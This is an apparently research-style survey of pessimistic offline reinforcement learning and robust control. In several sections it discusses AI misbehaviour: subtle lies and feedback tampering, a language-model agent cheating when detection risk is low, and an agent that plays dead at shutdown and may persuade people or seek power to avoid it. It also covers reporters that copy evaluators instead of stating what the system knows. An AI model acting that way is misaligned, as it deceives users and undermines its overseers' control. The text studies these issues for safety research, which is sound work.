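$$\hat P_p(\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s=\text{HALT}\\ \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

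$\hat P$ is the original learned model, and HALT is an artificial state that the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. The agent learns the policy that does best in this second model.

Here pessimism does change a model of what happens next. The planning model predicts that every unknown action leads to HALT, a state that doesn't exist in the real environment. The original model's predictions don't change, so a forecast's accuracy depends on which model produced it. If an engineer connected a question-answering interface to the planning model, it would predict disaster from dealings with anyone the records barely covered. Kidambi and colleagues note that the original model may be accurate even for a state-action pair labelled unknown, since the label only means that the agent can't guarantee the model's accuracy there.

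They also prove how far the planning model can misjudge a policy's return. Apart from ordinary errors in the learned model and the starting conditions, it can underestimate the return by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $T$ is the time at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. If that happens late or never, this term is small. The agent learns to avoid unknown pairs, so the planning model should predict the return of its final policy fairly well. In tests with simulated walking robots, the predicted return closely tracked the true one during training and never substantially exceeded it. Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly makes good predictions about what it does and can make poor ones about what it avoids. MOReL's planning model, however, would stay pessimistic about an avoided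 action even where the learned model was correct.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this idea, planning in an equivalent model whose halting state gives zero reward instead of a large penalty. Some other methods, such as RAMBO, change the learned transition model itself.

### CQL: lower values, no model

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, doesn't learn to predict the next state at all. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the usual training objective for the Q-function, so that training minimizes

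$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

The last part is the ordinary objective, which moves each value towards its target. The first part lowers the values in each state, the highest ones most. The part with $\hat\pi_\beta$, the frequency of each action in the records, raises the values of actions that people took. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both adjustments. Together, the adjustments lower the value of an action that has a high estimated value but is rare in the records.

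The learned value is a prediction of the agent's own future reward, and CQL makes that prediction pessimistic. CQL doesn't predict what other people will do. If an engineer trained a separate network on the same records to predict people's behaviour, CQL's extra term would not affect it.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's average value estimate for the actions a policy chooses is below the policy's true value. CQL can still overestimate individual actions, especially those common in the data. A simpler version, which only lowers values, gives a lower bound for every action but is more pessimistic overall.

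They also compared predicted values with the returns that the learned policies earned. The policies controlled a simulated hopping robot and were trained on records from a partly trained policy, from a policy's whole training history, or from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies. Each figure in the table is the predicted return minus the true return.

| Records | CQL | CQL, lowering only | Lowest of 2 Q-functions | Lowest of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
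|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained and expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | 3.71 million | 24,050 | 65.93 |
| Training history | −10.93 | −22.87 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| Partly trained | −7.48 | −156.70 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.32 |

BEAR, an older method, keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Taking the lowest estimate from several Q-functions is also a kind of pessimism, but even with twenty Q-functions the predictions were thousands too high. CQL's predictions were always too low, but by much less. The comparison covers three datasets for one simulated robot and gives only the differences between predicted and true returns, so it doesn't show how large CQL's errors were relative to the true return.

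### One action, two questions

The sharing example shows the difference between predicting events and predicting a return more clearly. Suppose the agent has 60 records of earlier decisions. In 54 of them it worked alone and earned 2 each time. In the other six it shared the task. The person helped five times, for a reward of 10 each time, and ruined the work once, for −20, so sharing earned 5 on average. Assume that these frequencies match the true probabilities and that each task ends after one step.

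Suppose the uncertainty $u$ about sharing in MOPO is 2 and $\lambda$ is 2. The penalty is $\lambda u = 4$, so sharing has a penalized value of 1 and the agent works alone.

Suppose six records are too few for MOReL to count sharing as known. The agent still receives the expected reward of 5 in the planning model, but then enters HALT. If $\kappa$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, staying there forever subtracts 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or 4 in total, so the value of sharing is again 1.

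For CQL, take a policy that shares half the time, although sharing makes up only a tenth of the records. If each action has its own entry in a table, the version of CQL that evaluates a fixed policy $\pi$ gives

$$Q(a)=R(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the estimated value of sharing is 5 − (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 1. The estimate for working alone, the common action, rises from 2 to about 2.44. The policy's average estimated value is 1.72, below the true 3.5, so the lower bound holds even though the value of working alone is overestimated.

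| Method | Likely next state after sharing | Likely return from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Task finished, with a probability of 5/6 | 1 with the penalty, 5 without it |
| MOReL | Task finished, 5/6, in the learned model; HALT, for certain, in the planning model | 1 in the planning model, 5 in the learned model |
| CQL | No answer | 1 |

If a user asks for the likely return and the agent reports the value that guided its choice, it will answer 1 under all three methods. This fits the definition of a leak, because raising $\lambda$, $\kappa$ or $\alpha$ would lower the reported return without any new evidence. With MOPO and MOReL, the agent can get the right answer by evaluating sharing in the learned model with the ordinary reward. With CQL, the trained Q-function includes the pessimism, so the agent would need another way to estimate the return.

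The user might also draw a false conclusion about the person. Someone who knew the payoffs of 10 and −20 could work out that an expected return of 1 implies a 30% chance of ruined work, when the rate in the records is about 17%. The agent has forecast only its own reward, but that forecast makes the person look less reliable. CQL's bias can therefore lead to false conclusions about other people when a user or another program treats the values as evidence.

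### How far off the numbers are

MOPO's lower bound depends on $u$ being at least as large as the model's error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots and measures uncertainty by the disagreement between five networks. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested that measure on records from a four-legged robot. The measure ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at a hundred simulated steps (1 would be a perfect ranking).

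The networks' disagreement was far too small, however. For a well-calibrated model with normally distributed errors, about 68% of outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation. At a hundred steps, only 4.6% did. One cause is that the released code starts every network's next step from the group's average prediction, so their predictions can't diverge as errors build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The networks also share most of their internal structure, which limits how much they can disagree.

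Singh's result doesn't affect MOPO's separation of forecast and penalty, but it weakens the case for treating the penalized return as a lower bound. A larger $\lambda$ could correct an uncertainty measure that was always too small by the same factor, but here the shortfall grew with the length of the simulation. This error is overconfidence, the opposite of expecting too much harm. Singh studied one robot with one set of records and didn't train a policy, so the practical effect is unknown. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also points out that good average calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration in rare cases where safety is at stake. For example, a model that is well calibrated for familiar people could be badly calibrated for strangers.

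*Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) reports that CQL, by contrast, tends to underestimate values severely, which causes trouble when the agent later starts learning from real experience. If a familiar action is worth 100 but CQL values it at 20, an agent that tries a new action and correctly learns that it is worth 30 will abandon the familiar action for the new one. *Cal-QL* (2023) prevents this by keeping learned values from falling below the value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the records. According to *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CQL penalizes rarely recorded states too heavily, and a larger $\alpha$ leads to a sharper drop in performance when the agent starts learning from real experience. The paper's method, which learns from several steps at a time, reduces the problem.

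*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) reports an exception. Among the algorithms tested, CQL's predictions were the closest to the recorded returns, while one other algorithm greatly overestimated them. But those returns came from whoever controlled the robot during data collection and don't show what CQL's own policy would have earned, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison by Kumar and colleagues.

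CQL's values are better suited to choosing actions than to telling a user what to expect, but it may be possible to correct them after training. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a test that groups states with similar predicted values and compares each group's prediction with the average reward plus discounted next value. A correction then makes the two match. It works with any value predictor, so an engineer could keep CQL's original values for choosing actions and use the corrected ones in reports. The correction is only right on average within a group, so a particular state's value could still be too low.

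### Caution at the moment of choice

Some recent methods leave the learned values alone and subtract the penalty only when the agent acts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, train several Q-functions by standard methods. When the agent has to act, it generates a set of candidate actions and scores each one partly by

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Std}(Q_i(s,a))$$

which is the average of the Q-functions minus a multiple of their disagreement. The rest of the score favours actions that are common in the records. Suppose the Q-functions value sharing at 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and agree that working alone is worth 2. Ignoring the second part of the score, sharing gets 1 when $\lambda$ is 2, so the agent works alone. When $\lambda$ is 1, sharing gets 3 and the agent shares. The average stays at 5 in both cases and is available to anyone who asks for a forecast.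 By contrast, *UNIQ* (2026) subtracts the disagreement from the targets during training, so it affects the learned values themselves.

In GEM, designers can change $\lambda$ without retraining. On standard tests of simulated movement, its results were competitive but not always the best. Trained on one mixture of moderate and expert records, it scored 101, compared with 96 for CQL and 105 for the strongest method.

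Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to earn reward and another to imitate the recorded behaviour. When the agent acts, it takes the median value of the first policy's proposed action and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between Q-functions. If the action looks too uncertain, the agent takes the imitation policy's action instead. The penalty is larger when the recorded runs all earned similar returns, because they probably cover a narrow range of behaviour.

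*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that can work without pessimistic values. It trains a policy only to imitate the records, then uses a separate Q-function to choose the best of several actions the policy proposes. This beat both plain imitation and methods that train the policy and Q-function together, and it stayed effective even with a simple Q-function that had no protection against overestimation. Presumably the proposed actions provide that protection by staying close to what people in the records did.

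The same approach works for language models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that generate many answers and return the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest. With too many answers, the system returns ones that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues propose an alternative that applies pessimism when choosing among the answers, and they prove that its performance doesn't get worse as the number of answers grows.

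Applying the penalty only when the agent chooses an action keeps it out of the forecast. But without pessimism in training, the values may be far too high, as they were for the groups of Q-functions in the CQL comparison. An agent could instead learn several values, each labelled with its degree of caution. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) trains lower bounds at many confidence levels, and the agent chooses a level as it gathers experience. The agent could then report 1 as a cautious lower bound without implying that it expects to earn 1.

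Ni and colleagues use no explicit pessimism. Their agent treats its learned models as a sample of what the world might be like and maximizes its average return over them. They illustrate the difference with two slot machines, where the recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always plays the first machine, even after deployment, so it never collects the missing evidence about the second, though it could easily do so. The averaging agent briefly tries the second machine and then settles on the better one. This test loses a little reward when the second machine is worse.

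On 33 datasets for harder tasks, their method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new best results on seven. It controlled overestimation by simulating long futures, often 64 to 512 steps, so that its estimates relied more on predicted rewards and less on guessed values. Severe overestimation returned when the simulations were short. These results suggest that an offline agent can avoid overrating what it hasn't tried without the pessimism of the 2020 methods, but it needs a model accurate enough to simulate hundreds of steps ahead.

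## Agents trained in a world model built by an adversary

MOPO and MOReL first fit a model to the recorded data and then add pessimism, so the system still contains a model without it. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen proposes making the model itself pessimistic. A learning algorithm called the Adversary builds a world-model in which the agent does badly, and the agent learns to act by training in it. The agent then behaves well partly because the world-model contains dangers that the real world may not. Whether the agent's forecasts become less accurate depends on what else people use that model for.

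### How the adversary chooses a world

The agent acts in the real world and records its observations and rewards. The adversary then searches for a world-model that fits these records. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts them, and the adversary can't pick a model whose loss is much higher than the best model's. Within that limit, it picks the one that gives the agent the least reward. The agent tries out actions in this model, which Cohen calls "Adversaryland", and learns the policy that does best there. In symbols, it looks for the policy that achieves

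$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\,:\,\text{loss}(m)\,\le\,\text{loss}(m^*)+c} V^{\pi}_{m}$$

where $m^*$ is the best-fitting model, $V^{\pi}_{m}$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in model $m$, and $c$ is the adversary's leeway. This is the maxmin rule, with the data deciding which models are in the set. A larger $c$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

The offline example has six records of sharing, in which the person helped five times and ruined the work once. In the best-fitting model, the chance of ruin is 17%. If the adversary can use any model that gives the records at least a third of the probability that the best-fitting model gives them, it can raise the chance of ruin to 45%. Sharing is then worth −3.6, so the agent works alone, which is worth 2. With sixty records in the same proportions, the adversary can't raise the chance of ruin above 25%. Sharing is then worth 2.6, so the agent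 shares. If the agent has no records of sharing with anyone, the adversary can assume that ruin is certain.

This limit applies to the total loss. If it applied to the average loss per record, the adversary could still use 45% with sixty records, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

### The argument that the agent won't lie

Suppose the designers collect training data in which every lie earned the lowest possible reward. At least two models fit the data equally well. In the first, which is probably more likely to be true, people punish the lies they recognize, and a subtle enough lie goes unpunished. In the second, every lie is followed by punishment.

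An ordinary agent that planned with the first model would tell subtle lies whenever they earned more reward than honesty. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 in that model and a subtle lie earns 0.9. The adversary lowers a lying agent's reward by choosing the second model, where the lie earns 0. The agent trains in that model, gets no reward when it tries subtle lies, and learns to be honest.

Cohen thinks this also removes a familiar problem with training, which is that an agent may later meet situations its training never covered, and nobody knows how it will generalize to them. In Adversaryland the agent can try lies that no human has ever encountered and learn from the punishment. Cohen makes the same argument about an agent that tampers with its own feedback. Even if successful tampering goes unpunished in the most likely model, the adversary can choose a model in which all tampering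 ends badly.

The argument works only if the adversary's search finds the model with universal punishment and that model stays within the loss limit. If the training data included a few subtle lies that earned a high reward, the model would predict those records badly and might exceed the limit.

The argument for honesty also works only if honesty has a better worst case than lying. If the data contain only questions that people could check, the adversary can choose a model that punishes every answer to an uncheckable question, whether true or false. True and false answers are then both worth 0, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the true one. An agent that could decline to answer for a small but reliable reward would do so. To get honest answers, the designers would need data that rule out models that punish them.

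When the argument works, the agent is honest because its training world contains a punishment that the most likely model doesn't predict. If a user asked this agent whether anyone would catch a particular subtle lie, and it answered based on Adversaryland, it would falsely say yes.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reports an experiment in which a pessimistic belief had this effect. The experimenters told a language-model agent to assume that the risk of being caught cheating was above 90%, then showed it the history of its actions and their results at each step. They ran ten trials at each true level of risk, and the agent stayed honest even when the true risk was zero. The pessimism came from a prompt rather than an adversary, so the experiment doesn't test Cohen's training method. It does show how such a belief can last, because an agent that doesn't cheat can't learn from its own history that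 cheating would go undetected.

### RAMBO, a system of this kind

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, built an offline reinforcement learner around the same game. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M}V^{\pi}_{\hat T},\qquad \mathcal M=\Big\{\hat T:\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_{\text{MLE}},\hat T)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}$$

where $\hat T$ is a model of the next state and reward, and $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ is the model that makes the records most probable. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. The average runs only over the states and actions in the records $\mathcal D$, so the limit $\xi$ doesn't restrict what the adversary predicts elsewhere. If the true environment is in the set, the worst-case value is never higher than the true value, so the agent gets a lower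 bound on how well its policy will do.

Finding the exact minimum would be too hard, so the program alternates between the two players. It first fits seven neural networks to the records in the ordinary way and keeps the five that best predict some records held back for testing. It then repeatedly improves the agent's policy, using a mixture of real records and short simulations, and adjusts the networks to reduce

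$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\hat T}-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first part makes disappointing next states more probable, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The second part keeps the model close to the records. Where there are no records, only the first part has a direct effect.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a world whose state is a single number, where higher is better, and whose action is a number between −1 and 1. The records cover only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and 0.3 is the best of these. An ordinary model extrapolates the trend and predicts that an action near 1 leads to the best state, so an agent that relies on it chooses 1. After fifteen rounds of adversarial training, the model still predicts the results of the recorded actions accurately, but it predicts low states for all other actions, so the agent chooses 0.3. The records contain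 no evidence that an action of 1 leads to a low state; the model predicts this because the agent would otherwise choose that action.

On twelve standard datasets for simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100 on each, RAMBO scored 826.2 in total. The best earlier method, MOReL, scored 773.0, and RAMBO without the adversary scored 694.4. Across six maze tasks, however, RAMBO scored 67.0, while the best method that learned no model scored 378.0.

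The adversary's effect varied a lot between datasets. For a hopping robot, adding the adversary raised one score from 36.7 to 93.5 with simulations of the same length. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset and reported the best. But for four of the twelve walking datasets, the best setting had $\lambda$ at zero, which turns the adversary off.

### Later versions

*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu et al., 2026) examined why RAMBO's published $\lambda$ was only 0.0003. On records from a simulated running robot, the agent's value estimates hardly differed between $\lambda$ settings of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 the estimates fell without limit, and at 0.1 training collapsed. RAMBO therefore gave designers little control over how pessimistic the model became.

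Their own method, ROMI, finds the lowest-value state within a small change of each recorded next state, then trains the model to predict states with about that value. The size of the allowed change sets the level of pessimism, and training stayed stable when they varied it from 0.01 to 10. ROMI scored 953.5 on the twelve walking datasets, against 804.1 for RAMBO in the same comparison. Count-MORL, which penalizes rarely recorded actions, scored 927.5, so most of the improvement over RAMBO didn't require an adversary.

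A model trained only to predict values this low became less accurate about the states themselves. Qiao and colleagues corrected for this by returning to ordinary prediction of the records, but weighting the records in a way that still favours pessimistic values. In the sharing example, counting the one ruined task twice would raise the estimated chance of ruin from 17% to 29%. RAMBO mostly distorts predictions about unfamiliar actions, but this kind of weighting can also distort predictions about people the agent knows well.

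In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the agent anticipate how the adversary will respond to a change in the agent's policy. Their method, ROMBRL, also adjusts the weight on the misfit limit during training, whereas RAMBO keeps it fixed. They tested agents on nine walking datasets, then added random noise to the robots' movements.

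| Method | Average score without noise | Average score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |

MOBILE, which penalizes uncertainty and has no adversary, did best in the environment that the records came from, but ROMBRL did best when that environment changed. ROMBRL also had the lowest average error in three simulated tasks of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. These results support using an adversary to choose actions in a changed environment, but they don't test whether the adversary's model predicts that environment correctly.

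The adversary can be separate from the world model. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025), a second player with its own policy opposes the agent during training. In principle, an engineer could leave that player out when generating a forecast. "Adversarial" can also describe a method for making the world model more accurate. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), an adversary searches for the small input changes that most worsen the model's predictions, regardless of the agent's reward, and the model is then trained on the changed inputs.

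### Keeping one model or two

RAMBO's adversarial training overwrites the accurate model it started from. If an engineer keeps only the final networks and connects them to a question-answering interface, the answers will include the pessimism that this training added. The system could report a 45% chance of ruin for the person with six records, when the records support 17%, and certain ruin for a stranger.

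This is the simplest kind of leak, and changing the rewards would expose it. If lower states were better in the example with one number, the adversary would predict high states for the untried actions, even though the records were unchanged.

Explanations have the same problem. An agent that says "I worked alone because this person would have ruined the task" may be describing its training world correctly while making a false accusation. An accurate explanation would be "I worked alone because the records don't rule out that this person would ruin the task." Rigter and colleagues suggest using adversarial models to generate imagined worst-case sequences of events, to help people interpret what an agent has learned. This could be useful if users know the sequences are imagined.

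The final model may not describe a consistent worst case. RAMBO's adversary uses simulations of the agent's current policy to lower that policy's value. Early in training, when the agent still shares with strangers, the adversary makes the model predict that strangers are dangerous. Once the agent stops sharing, the simulations no longer include sharing, so that prediction may remain unchanged for the rest of training. The finished model can therefore exaggerate the dangers of plans that the agent gave up long ago.

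The obvious alternative is to save a copy of the first model and use it for every forecast and explanation. RAMBO's model consists of five small networks, so a copy would take little storage. ROMBRL already stores the ordinary best-fitting model, measures the adversary's misfit against it, and draws samples from it during training.

The best-fitting model can also be wrong where there are no records. In the example with one number, it wrongly recommended an action of 1. But its errors don't lean toward the outcomes that are worst for the agent, and a user can compare the two models to see how tightly the records constrain the prediction. With six records of sharing, the models give estimates of 17% and 45%. With sixty, they give 17% and 25%. If they give 17% and 100%, the records provide almost no information about this person, and the agent should say so.

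Keeping a second, accurate model doesn't remove the pessimism from the policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of an agent capable of pursuing many different goals determines a model of what its actions lead to, within some margin of error. If such an agent were trained only in an adversary's world model, the model recovered from its policy would presumably resemble the adversary's. RAMBO's agent pursues a single reward, so the proof doesn't cover it. Still, someone who inferred an agent's beliefs from its behaviour could get the pessimistic model even if the accurate one was also stored.

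Planning in a world that the designers know to be false can also have unintended results. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that plans as though its shutdown button did nothing, so that it has no reason to protect the button. If the agent learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap the agent if it didn't, the agent may "play dead" when somebody presses it. Playing dead reduces its reward, so it may try to persuade people or gain power to avoid having to do so. An accurate second model would let designers predict this behaviour, but wouldn't prevent it.

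### The God who hates Tuesday ferries

The adversary can invent dangers that no designer would take seriously. Cohen's example is a God who hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If the records include no Tuesday ferry trips, a world with this God fits the records perfectly, so the agent stays off the ferry. An adversary could also invent a colleague who betrays anyone who shares work with them on a Tuesday. If the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent can't act at all.

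One of Cohen's replies is to make the agent pessimistic only about questions the designers choose. With a dataset of truths and lies, they can make it pessimistic about the question "Am I telling a lie right now?" and neutral about everything else. The agent avoids statements that might be lies, but takes the ferry. It would also judge strangers by its ordinary forecast, unless the designers put "Is this person hostile?" on the list. This seems the best way to stop the adversary from inventing hostile people. But designers must name the dangers in advance, which Cohen and Hutter's 2020 design was meant to make unnecessary.

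Designers can also limit the adversary by adding data. A single safe ferry trip rules out a God who always punishes the passengers at once. The adversary can then propose a God who punishes them only when it rains, but each such change leaves it fewer cases to exploit. Cohen also points to the 2020 agent, whose mentor can supply trips that the agent would never take by itself.

How long a false fear can last is a separate matter. Ebtekar and Cohen give a bound for their agent, in which the fear comes from its initial beliefs and not from an adversary. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the agent's best option looks worse than the threshold for calling a mentor is at most

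$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $-L$ is the feared reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight on the true environment. With $L=100$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a weight of 1%, this is about 46,000 steps. The true number could be far smaller. Cohen's essay gives no comparable figure for an agent trained by an adversary.

Cohen's other reply is to count a model's complexity as part of its loss. Describing a God who cares about ferries takes extra information, which uses up some of the adversary's leeway. If this God adds 30 bits to the description of the world and the leeway is 20 bits, the adversary can't use that model, and the agent can take the ferry.

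But the leeway must still be large enough to include the models that keep the agent safe. If "every lie meets punishment" needs 10 more bits than the best model, a leeway of 20 bits includes it and a leeway of 5 doesn't. Designers therefore need the useful fears to be simpler than the silly ones, which isn't guaranteed. Hostile strangers are an awkward case because "This person will ruin the work" is a short description of something that does happen. A complexity penalty that excludes the God could easily leave the hostile stranger in place.

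Cohen argues that if all of this fails, an agent too pessimistic to be useful still fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. That is probably true if the agent does nothing when it predicts a bad worst case, and doing nothing is safe. But the agent might also have a reliable defensive option. Suppose that, in its records, locking everyone else out of a shared project has always earned 3, while the worst case of leaving it open is −20. The agent will lock out its colleagues even though they are harmless, and they will experience this as hostility.

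### A missing diamond and ten reporters

Cohen also applies pessimism directly to what an AI system reports. A capable system may know things that its users can't observe, and eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training it to report its beliefs about those things honestly. This is difficult because training can reward the system as much for saying what its human evaluators would conclude as for saying what it believes.

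In the standard example, from Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in 2021, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A program called a reporter uses the system's internal state to answer whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter translates the system's own information about the diamond, and another predicts what a person watching the video would say. If every label in the training data is right, the two are equally accurate in training. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the video still show it, the second reporter will wrongly answer that the diamond is there.

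Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, a training method that doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others can't guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training.

Cohen proposes training several reporters and treating the diamond as gone if any of them reports that it is. Training can't distinguish the good reporter from the bad ones, but that doesn't matter as long as the group includes the good one. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because the method doesn't require picking a single reporter.

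Errors in the training labels are a more serious threat. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator. Ten such reporters would therefore all miss the same theft. Cohen's method might still work despite a few errors if it also accepted reporters that fit the labels slightly less well than the best one.

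The price is false alarms. Suppose there are ten reporters, the diamond is safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly saying that it's gone. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

If each reporter raises a false alarm 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% with ten reporters and 64% with twenty. Reporters trained on the same data will probably share some errors, which would lower these figures. If all ten always erred together, the rate would stay at 5%. Requiring two reporters to agree cuts the rate for ten independent reporters to about 9%, but then the alarm won't go off if only one reporter is translating what the system knows. If one reporter is enough to trigger the alarm, keeping the overall rate at 5% with ten independent reporters requires each to raise a false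 alarm only about 0.5% of the time.

An alarm that rings this often can still be worth having, because checking on a diamond does much less harm than losing it. But the alarm doesn't mean the diamond is probably gone. Suppose thieves succeed on 1% of nights and the alarm always rings when they do. It also rings on about 40% of the other nights, so after an alarm the chance the diamond is gone is about 2.5%.

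Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. On a night with an alarm and no other evidence, the honest answer would be that the diamond is still there. The system should ring the alarm anyway, and tell anyone who asks that the chance of a theft is 2.5%.

Cohen's alternative design trains one reporter with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is there, so it learns to answer "gone" whenever plausible models disagree. A guard who hears "gone" can't tell whether the system has found a theft likely or has only failed to rule one out. If the guard then detains the last visitor, that person may be accused only because the system couldn't rule out a theft. Giving the alarm and the probability of theft as separate outputs would avoid this.

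## Robust control when part of the state is hidden

A controller for an aircraft or a factory seldom observes everything it needs, so it has to estimate the rest from noisy sensors and act on the estimate. Control engineers proved long ago that, in one standard problem, a controller can do these two jobs separately and perform just as well. Its estimates then don't depend on how bad any outcome would be. This separation changes when designers stop trusting the model and want the controller to be robust, meaning that it should still do well if the model is somewhat wrong. In some designs, the estimate of the present state then depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

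### Estimate first, then act

In the standard problem, the state and the sensor readings follow

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t$$

where $x_t$ is the hidden state, $u_t$ is the action, $y_t$ is the reading, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. The controller pays a cost that grows with the square of the state's distance from a target and the square of the action. As Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, the best action is $K_t\hat x_t$, where $\hat x_t$ is the average value of the state given all the readings so far. The multiplier $K_t$ depends on the dynamics and the costs, but the costs play no part in $\hat x_t$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an algorithm called the Kalman filter computes $\hat x_t$ by predicting the next state and then correcting the prediction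 by a fraction of the error in the predicted reading.

Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* describes the separation principle as estimating the state while ignoring the control problem, then using the estimate as if it were the actual state. This approach needs a proof because the most accurate estimate isn't automatically the best one to act on. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it works here because the controller knows its own action, so the action's effect cancels out of the estimation error and the controller can't change that error.

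A more general version replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), one function turns the observations into a probability for each hidden state, and a second function turns those probabilities into an action. For the agent deciding whether to share a task, the first function gives a 5% chance that the person is hostile, and the second turns that probability into a choice about sharing. Doubling the penalty for ruined work could change that choice but not the 5% probability.

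The separation principle can fail even when worst-case evaluation does not leak into the agent's predictions. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies sensors whose readings depend on both the state and the action, so the action affects how accurate the next estimate will be. Acting as if the state estimate were exact is no longer optimal in this setting, but the Kalman filter still gives the correct probabilities for the hidden state.

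### Caution moves into the forecast

Conversely, a form of separation can survive even though the forecasts are distorted. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent showed this in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004). They start from a 1950s result by Herbert Simon and Henri Theil. A decision maker with a linear model and quadratic payoffs can solve its problem as if it knew the future, then replace the unknown values with its best forecasts. More noise lowers its expected payoff but doesn't change its decisions.

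Hansen and Sargent then suppose that the decision maker doubts its model and imagines an opponent who can add disturbances to the model's random shocks. The opponent is penalized in proportion to the square of each disturbance. The first step of the solution is unchanged. In the second step, the decision maker forecasts with the model that the opponent has disturbed. All of its caution is therefore in the forecasts, rather than in the payoffs as in MOPO.

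One example is a consumer who divides an uncertain income between spending and saving. A consumer who doubts the model forecasts future income with pessimistically slanted probabilities, applies the ordinary spending formula to that forecast, and so saves more. With numbers based on postwar US data, this consumer saves exactly as much as one who trusts the model but is more patient, valuing a payoff one period away at 0.9995 of its present worth instead of 0.9971. An observer can't tell from savings records alone which of the two has the pessimistic forecast, but the two would value risky future payoffs differently.

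### How tilting works

Hansen and Sargent (2005) extend this to hidden states in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of hidden state $z$ that the agent gets by applying Bayes' rule in its reference model. The tilted probability is

$$\hat q(z)=\frac{q(z)\,e^{-V(z)/\theta}}{\sum_{z'}q(z')\,e^{-V(z')/\theta}}.$$

$V(z)$ is the value the agent expects from now on if it follows the plan under evaluation and the hidden state is $z$. $\theta$ sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. The tilting disappears when $\theta$ is very large, and nearly all the probability moves to the states the agent values least when $\theta$ is small.

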